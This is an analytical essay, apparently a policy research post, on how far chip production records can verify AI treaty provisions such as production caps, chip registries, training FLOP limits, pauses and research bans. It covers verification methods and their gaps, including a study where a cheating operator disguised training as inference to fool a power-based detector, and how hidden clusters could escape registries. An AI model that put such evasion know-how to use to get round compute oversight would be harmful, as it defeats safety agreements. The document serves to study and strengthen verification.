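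Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, and much of the progress before 2026 came from later stages of training. So the METR result is good evidence that progress can speed up with no earlier sign in the chip supply, but it does not separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of larger runs.

### Why compute still matters

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are consistent because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A developer with ten times as many chips can also apply any given algorithm at ten times the scale.

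backslashN took Anthropic's disclosure as very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One proposal, known as Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If dangerous models need less compute than the plan assumes, clusters outside the monitoring could use the published advances. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, drew the narrower conclusion that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes and that a pause could therefore not last as long.

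Nesov answers that it depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, and the strongest of them, Claude Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Nesov considers a case in which Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods found in 2026 are three times as efficient. A secret project using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, or 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. That is a large project, but several million H100-equivalents have no publicly named owner.

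Nesov's reply holds for today's best models, but only for a while. Another threefold gain would reduce the number of chips needed for the same model to about 9,600. A chip count can therefore limit who can build each year's most advanced models much better than it can keep a particular level of ability out of reach.

### Evidence that reaches the run itself

Without instruments, a person standing beside a running server can tell almost nothing about what it is computing. Shavit proposed weight snapshots as one solution, and researchers have since studied many others.

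Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts on how to verify work that takes thousands of AI chips for several months. Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, splits the task into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, check that the models, data and code meet the treaty's requirements, account for all the work done in known data centers, and make sure that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Production records directly help only with the last part.

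The study describes six layers of verification. A full version of each could verify compliance alone:

| Layer | How it could reveal a run | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of its work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
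| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work a site did, and inspectors repeat parts of the declared work | Someone has to make and install the sensors and build trusted clusters for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Employees' accounts contradict each other | Some people can lie undetected |
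| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries find it hard to check the results |

The last three could give some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

The third layer uses a chip count as supporting evidence. Suppose a site has 29,000 H100s and can therefore perform about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The operator says it served users and provides records for 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which inspectors confirm by repeating a sample. The other 2 × 10^25 FLOP may be idle time or a hidden training run. Power meters could show whether the chips were idle, but the site's estimated capacity also depends on utilization. If inspectors know only that the chips could have reached between 35% and 45% utilization, the capacity is between 0.875 and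 1.125 × 10^26 FLOP. That range spans 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than an entire training run of 10^25 FLOP would use. The study lists estimating the best utilization that a given job can reach on a given cluster as an open research problem.

Power readings may also reveal what type of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 and trained a program to classify its work. On AI models absent from its training data, the program distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was recognizable mainly when the chip updated the model's parameters, which does not happen during inference.

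Gargiulo and Kulp then acted as a cheating operator and disguised training as inference in four ways, producing 680 more recordings. They trained the detector on three of the tricks and tested it on the fourth, rotating through all four. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four tricks, but a cheater would choose the trick that works best and might invent a fifth.

A 3% error rate would also be a problem at scale. If it applied to chips that were only serving users, measuring 10,000 of them once would produce about 300 false alarms. But a large training run would show up on thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could ignore scattered alarms and look for large groups of them. Nobody has shown that this works in a full data center with an uncooperative owner. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the related task of checking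 whether a chip's electric current matches the work its owner has declared, also using measurements from an H200.

Other researchers focus on the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) deals with recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, using equipment that does not require both sides to trust the same processor. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors could use such a record. Taps on the cables commit the owner to a record of the traffic that the owner cannot later change, while the owner keeps the readable data. Inspectors later pick parts of the record at random, and the owner must enter the data for those parts into a secure facility. The facility repeats the computation and reports only what both sides have agreed to disclose.

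Checking that a cluster only serves users is probably easier than checking how it trains. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in the easier check, which would aim to show that monitored chips run only inference from permitted models. This could support a complete pause on training. Verifying that a training run stayed below a FLOP limit is harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Lui warns against relying only on the easier method, since governments might then have no way to check an agreement that permits limited training.

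The field has grown quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss methods including sensors, repeated computation and cryptographic proofs. In November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on cooperation between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The paper considers three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Shih and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as talks with governments and companies.

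None of the technical methods is ready for a treaty that takes effect now. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stay off. Better tools would allow the data centers to serve users while the pause continued.

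## Which treaty provisions production data can support

The draft treaty that would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered comes from MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is written for a coalition led by the United States and China, and aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It has rules on making, holding and using chips, so it is a good test of how much of a treaty production data can support.

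Whether production data can support a provision depends on how a breach would affect the records of toolmakers, foundries, memory makers and packaging plants. If the records would show the breach itself, they can verify the provision on their own. If they would only expose a contradiction in what a country has declared, they can serve as a cross-check. If they would look the same with or without a breach, they cannot help verify the provision. For nearly every provision, inspectors would need access to the plants and their books, because outside estimates are too rough.

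### Halting or capping production

Scher and colleagues would let production continue wherever inspectors can follow each new chip from the making of its memory and dies to its installation in a declared data center. Plants that inspectors can't track would have to stop making AI chips. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, could also cap the world's annual output. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production quotas in its "Compute Pause Button", a set of measures to stop dangerous training runs by restricting access to chips.

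A full halt is easier to confirm than a cap because a single AI chip made after the deadline proves a violation. Inspectors don't need to know the yield or die size, and the two sides don't have to agree on past production. Any activity on a packaging line for AI chips is suspicious. Under a cap, the lines are supposed to be running, and chips over the limit look the same as those within it. A plant could also hide the excess by recording working chips as scrap.

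The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned a whole class of weapons. For 13 years, inspectors could watch designated former missile plants, weigh the vehicles that left and in some cases x-ray them. They only had to check vehicles large enough to carry a missile. An AI chip fits in a hand, so inspecting vehicles as they leave a factory would be a poor way to enforce a cap on chips.

A halt that covers only AI chips is harder to confirm than a complete shutdown. Foundries would keep making phone and computer processors, so a violation would barely change the number of wafer starts. It would be much more visible in HBM and advanced packaging, where most lines would be idle. Inspectors would still have to check what the packaging plants make, because Huawei's 950PR doesn't use HBM.

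The treaty must also specify which step has to stop. If it bans only new wafer starts, packaging plants can keep finishing chips from existing dies for about four months. At the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, Nvidia alone would ship about 7 million H100-equivalents in that time. If the treaty bans only packaging, foundries can stockpile dies for a quick restart.

A cap also needs a unit, since 1 million B200s are as fast as about 2.5 million H100s. Scher and colleagues want the cap to allow for replacing aging chips and for modest growth, but nobody has good figures on how long chips last. If the world had 20 million chips that lasted five years, replacing them would take 4 million a year. If they lasted eight years, it would take 2.5 million, and a cap of 4 million would let the stock grow by 1.5 million a year.

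If inspectors had full access, production data alone could verify a production halt or cap at known plants. For a secret plant, inspectors would depend on intelligence agencies and toolmakers' sales records.

### New plants, machines and built-in limits

Scher and colleagues want monitoring to ensure that nobody sets up an unmonitored supply chain, so countries would in effect have to give notice of new plants. Machine deliveries or servicing at an undeclared address would reveal a breach. This method works well for plants that need ASML's EUV machines, but less well for plants that use older second-hand machines or machines from domestic toolmakers. Production data are therefore only a cross-check for this provision.

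The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Sales of AI chips between member countries would normally go ahead, but sales of the equipment to make them would need the consent of every member of the executive council. Scher and colleagues explain that chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a country could join the treaty, use imported equipment to build a chip industry, and then withdraw. The rule would give both the United States and China a veto over ASML's exports of machines for making AI chips. Chinese customers bought a third of the systems ASML sold in 2025, so the rule would probably be among the hardest to negotiate.

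It would be fairly easy to enforce for EUV machines, because ASML sells so few that an inspector could match each one to an approval and then to a place on a factory floor. But the draft also covers equipment for deposition, etching, measurement, testing and packaging, and it applies to sales within a country. To check whether a Chinese toolmaker had sold an etching machine to a Chinese foundry, inspectors would have to rely on the two companies' records.

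Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose building limits into chips, such as a tamper-proof cap on the FLOP a chip can perform, licenses that a chip needs to keep working, and restrictions that let a chip connect only to a fixed group of others. The final test at the packaging plant could confirm that each chip has the required feature, and inspectors could open a sample to check that the circuit matches the approved design. Production data alone could therefore verify this provision up to the moment of sale, but they could not show whether an owner later disabled the feature.

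These features do not exist yet in a form that governments could rely on. Scher and colleagues expect that developing versions that resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years. At Nvidia's expected rate for 2026, two more years of production would add about 46 million H100-equivalents that lack these features. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that engineers could retrofit existing chips within one to two years, but only if inspectors already know where the chips are. The owner of a hidden chip could decline to update it.

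### Declaring, registering and moving chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to gather all clusters above the limit in declared facilities. It would also have to submit a registry of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. If a country declared too few chips, its total would be lower than the number plants had delivered there. Production data can reveal such a shortfall but not who has the missing chips, and smuggling can make the delivery figures wrong for a given country. Production data is an essential check on the registry's totals because a sample drawn from the registry can include only listed chips.

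Other rules in the draft would make the cross-check more accurate. Outsiders now have to guess how many chips have been scrapped and how many are in transit. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner could no longer explain a gap by claiming to have scrapped old chips. Countries would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, which would account for most of those in transit.

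The exemption for small clusters, by contrast, makes it harder to detect hidden chips by comparing production with the register. Scher and colleagues chose not to register every chip, partly because they expect few to remain outside larger clusters. But if small owners held 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in March 2026, about 200,000 would legally be missing from the register. A hidden project with that many could complete seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days and leave the same gap between production and the register. Registering every sale of a data center chip would close this loophole but create more paperwork for small buyers.

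Delivery records can help verify that chips have moved to monitored sites, but mainly for new chips, which inspectors would follow until installation. The manufacturer's records for a chip sold in 2024 end with the first buyer. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also consider moving the chips in stages, with sites above 100,000 declared within 10 days and sites above 10,000 in the following 30 days. This would start with the sites that are easiest for agencies to find, but it would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

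If the figures do not match, the next step is a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and each country would receive at most 20 inspections a year. That might be enough to check a few suspicious warehouses, but finding small clusters could take thousands. The executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. A shortfall in the production count would still be useful then, because the country that refused the visit would have to explain the shortfall.

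The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a US–China proposal from July 2026, depends even more on knowing where chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan's first steps as joint control over the supply of new chips and common knowledge of the location of all existing ones. The agreement is meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the proposal, the plan would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites. Production records could verify joint control of new supply, but they could support the claim about existing chips only as a cross-check.

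### Destroying part of the stock

The United States and China could also agree to destroy part of their chips. Inspectors can watch the destruction, so the difficult part is knowing how many chips each side had to begin with. If r is the share of the counted chips that a country destroys and m is the share of its true stock that inspectors missed, then:

share of true stock remaining = (1 − r) + r × m

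Suppose the other side has 100 chips and inspectors find 95. Destroying 90% of those leaves 9.5, plus the 5 they missed. About 15% of the stock remains instead of 10%. The error matters more as the cut gets deeper:

| Share of counted chips destroyed | Intended remainder | Remainder if inspectors missed 5% | Remainder if they missed a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 40% |
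| 99% | 1% | 6% | 34% |

The missed chips are also the most dangerous. If a treaty cut the chip stock by 90% but the original count missed 5% of the chips, about a third of the remaining chips would be in places that inspectors don't know about.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects that intelligence agencies on either side could easily estimate the other's chip count to within 5%, and considers this enough for a minimal version of such a deal. One reason is that Greenblatt doesn't expect governments to hide chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records would exist. The two governments could also try to prove their chip counts to each other.

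According to a reply to Greenblatt, public estimates differ far more. SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, in H100-equivalents, is about 50% higher than Bloomberg's. If inspectors used the lower figure and the higher one were true, they would miss a third of the chips, as in the last column of the table. Intelligence agencies are also unlikely, according to the reply, to do better than independent researchers within the next few years. China and the United States might reasonably distrust production records supplied by each other's companies, especially if there was little time to check them.

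Estimating Nvidia's total output to within 5% is plausible, since Epoch AI came within 2% of the company's own figure using only public information. That accuracy is much less plausible for the number of chips in China, because estimates of smuggling differ more than fivefold and Nvidia's records would not be enough to determine the true figure, even if China trusted them. Intelligence agencies may have better sources, but no public evidence shows that they can get within 5%.

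A count that is too high also causes trouble. If the United States overestimates China's stock, China will appear to be cheating when it cannot hand over chips it does not have. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty avoided this problem by listing the ships to be scrapped by name. A chip treaty could list serial numbers, which would leave no doubt about whether a country had destroyed the listed chips. Uncertainty would remain only about unlisted chips.

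A treaty that reduces the stock of AI chips also has to limit production, because Nvidia alone could replace 90% of the world's March 2026 stock in less than ten months.

### Cluster and training limits

The draft limits unmonitored clusters to the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory, 1,280 gigabytes. The memory limit covers chips such as the H20, which are slow but good at running models. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them exceed 25 billion bits per second, or if a network lets them work together. Someone could therefore breach the limit by connecting three legally bought servers with eight H100s each. This would not change the plant's records, so production data can help enforce the limit only by flagging large first deliveries.

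For training, Scher and colleagues propose three thresholds. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each one, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization:

| Training FLOP | Rule above this amount | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | The run needs approval and monitoring | 7 days |
| 10^23 | Nobody may train an existing model further | 72 days |
| 10^24 | Nobody may train a model | 2 years |

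The last row shows why 16 H100s seemed a safe size to leave unmonitored. But the row above it shows that the owner of a cluster too small to need declaring could break the rule on existing models in about ten weeks. Developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to drop to 8 H100s, though that would only double the time needed to break the rule.

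The draft specifies how to count operations in different number formats, which such limits often leave ambiguous. It counts the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number of operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher, so a developer can't get under the limit by training with numbers that have fewer bits.

Production data can't reveal a breach of any of these thresholds. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, about 290 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is 1/70,000 of the March stock, far less than the error in any count. A count could rule out a breach only by people with a handful of chips, most of whom the draft exempts.

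Al Ramiah and colleagues cite much higher figures from regulatory proposals, such as 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster, which is the speed of about 100,000 H100s. Satellites can find a site that large, and delivery records might also point to it. But an owner who stayed just under the cluster limit could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days, so inspectors would still have to check what the cluster was doing.

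Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the limits. The experts could lower the FLOP threshold when a developer matches an earlier model on a broad set of tests using less computation. They would learn this from tests of models, not from chip production data.

### Approvals, pauses and waiting periods

Under the draft, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The developer must submit its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. The chips' production records would not show whether someone had trained without permission.

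*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a milder agreement between the United States and China. Each side could train whatever it liked but would have to declare runs above a certain size in advance. AI companies and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with inventories of chips. The secretariat could use an inventory to work out whose records it should have, and production data would help to show that the inventory is complete. Production data would therefore be an indirect check on the declarations, which could still be false about how the listed chips are used.

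Verifying a pause on all training mostly means watching data centers. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were training a model, Scher and colleagues would have the owners switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside staff at laboratories and data centers, question them and examine the equipment. Production data cannot show whether anyone is training during a pause, but they do show how much computing power each side would have when the pause ended, which could affect how long it lasted. If plants kept working through a one-year pause, Nvidia's output alone would exceed the entire March 2026 stock.

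AI companies have proposed rules that are even further removed from chip production. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation for frontier AI companies that would include risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI that improves AI. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

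A company could break such a rule using chips it already has, by giving its researchers access to a model too early. Evaluators inside the company might notice, but chip plants would have no record of it. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips, and production data are much more useful for those.

### Limits on capability and bans on research

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI's capabilities may surpass people's and have safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman want limits even on perfectly aligned AI because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond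 our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

To apply such a limit, companies need a way to measure capability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity. To measure perplexity, an inspector would have to test the model's predictions directly, and the number of chips used to train it would not affect the result. Production records would not be a good guide to which companies to test either, since OpenAI mostly uses chips that other companies own.

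Scher and colleagues also want to ban some research, because better algorithms would let developers train stronger models without exceeding the FLOP limit. The ban would cover research on more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and faster AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Most of this research would not show up in chip production data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the algorithmic improvements behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those improvements with less computing power than 8 H100s provide, which is half of what the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. The rest took more, and some ideas can be shown to work only in large experiments, so controlling big clusters would still slow researchers down. But inspectors could detect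 a forbidden experiment only by monitoring how the clusters were used.

The paper lists 28 ways to verify or support a research ban, including whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants and automated reviews of code. Only two involve making chips. Inspectors could watch how companies use chip design software and check whether new chips from the foundries are better than the treaty allows. Both apply only to a ban on research into better AI chips. Production records are a useful cross-check for that ban because a company has to have an improved chip manufactured before it can sell it. But they would not reveal a design that its inventors kept on a computer until the treaty ended.

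### The case for watching the plants

Suppose a treaty body had a complete register of chips today but no access to chip plants. Nvidia is expected to produce an average of about 440,000 H100-equivalents a week in 2026. If one week's output went to unregistered buyers, they could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run, twice the size of Grok 4's, in 100 days. Checks on the registered chips would not detect this run, however well they worked. This is the best argument that a treaty needs production monitoring, even if most of its rules concern how chips are used.

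Production monitoring is also available sooner than reliable checks on what chips compute, and it gives the other side months of warning if a country expands its chip output before leaving the treaty.

Governments may also find production data easier to accept. Daley argues that every improvement in verification can expose valuable secrets, and that limiting the exposure leaves more uncertainty. A count of finished chips reveals much less than a log of training jobs, which could show how a laboratory builds its models. Foundries would still worry about revealing their yields and customers.

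### The case that it gives false confidence

Governments that know only what share of chips is tracked could wrongly conclude that two agreements are equally safe. If Plan A tracked 98.5% of chips, the remaining 1.5% of the March 2026 stock would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. This might be tolerable under Plan A, because the monitored projects would grow rapidly in the early 2030s and leave a hidden one far behind. But the same run would be a thousand times the legal limit under the treaty of Scher and colleagues.

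The figure would also become less meaningful if algorithms kept improving, because each year fewer missing chips would be enough for a given training run, while the percentage on the register stayed the same. Scher and colleagues admit that new ways of building AI with far fewer chips could defeat their treaty, which is one reason they want to restrict research. The summary of Plan A mentions an assumed ten-year window before people can build computing power that nobody can track.

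A count of AI chips leaves out the computing power in consumer devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. No government could organize that in secret, so the gap is not serious at present. It could become serious if the production of consumer devices grew many times over.

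The worst outcome might be a treaty that contains only the rules that are easy to check. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. Daley describes these numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections. An AI treaty could similarly set strict limits on making chips and none on training with the tens of millions that already exist.

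This objection is strongest against a treaty with a low training limit that has to last for decades. It is much weaker against a short-term agreement about the very largest runs, because these need so many chips that a good count can rule out most hidden ones. Either way, a treaty body could reduce the risk by reporting how large a training run the untracked chips could complete instead of the percentage of chips it had tracked.

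### Provisions and verdicts

| Provision | What a breach would look like in production records | Can production data verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt on making AI chips | Memory deliveries, packaging work or any chip made after the deadline | Alone, at known plants |
| Annual cap on output | An audited total above the limit, perhaps disguised as scrap | Alone, if inspectors check the scrap |
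| Notice of new plants | Machines delivered to or serviced at an undeclared address | Cross-check |
| Limits on equipment transfers | A machine without an approved buyer or missing from its plant | Alone for new EUV machines, otherwise a cross-check |
| Required security features | Chips that lack the feature at the final test | Alone until sale; no bearing on later tampering |
| Declared totals | Deliveries, minus certified destruction, above the declared number | Cross-check |
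| Chip registry | Serial numbers that are missing from the list | Cross-check |
| Moving chips to monitored sites | New chips that never arrive; usually nothing for older ones | Cross-check |
| Destroying part of the stock | A starting total below what production implies | Cross-check |
| Cluster limits | Nothing after the first delivery | No bearing |
| Training thresholds | Nothing | No bearing, except to clear very small owners |
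| Prior approval or declaration of runs | Nothing directly; the inventory shows whose records are missing | Indirect cross-check |
| Pause on training | Nothing | No bearing |
| Waiting periods between models | Nothing | No bearing |
| Limits on capability | Nothing | No bearing |
| Ban on research into AI algorithms | Nothing | No bearing |
| Ban on research into better AI chips | A new chip that is better than the treaty allows | Cross-check |
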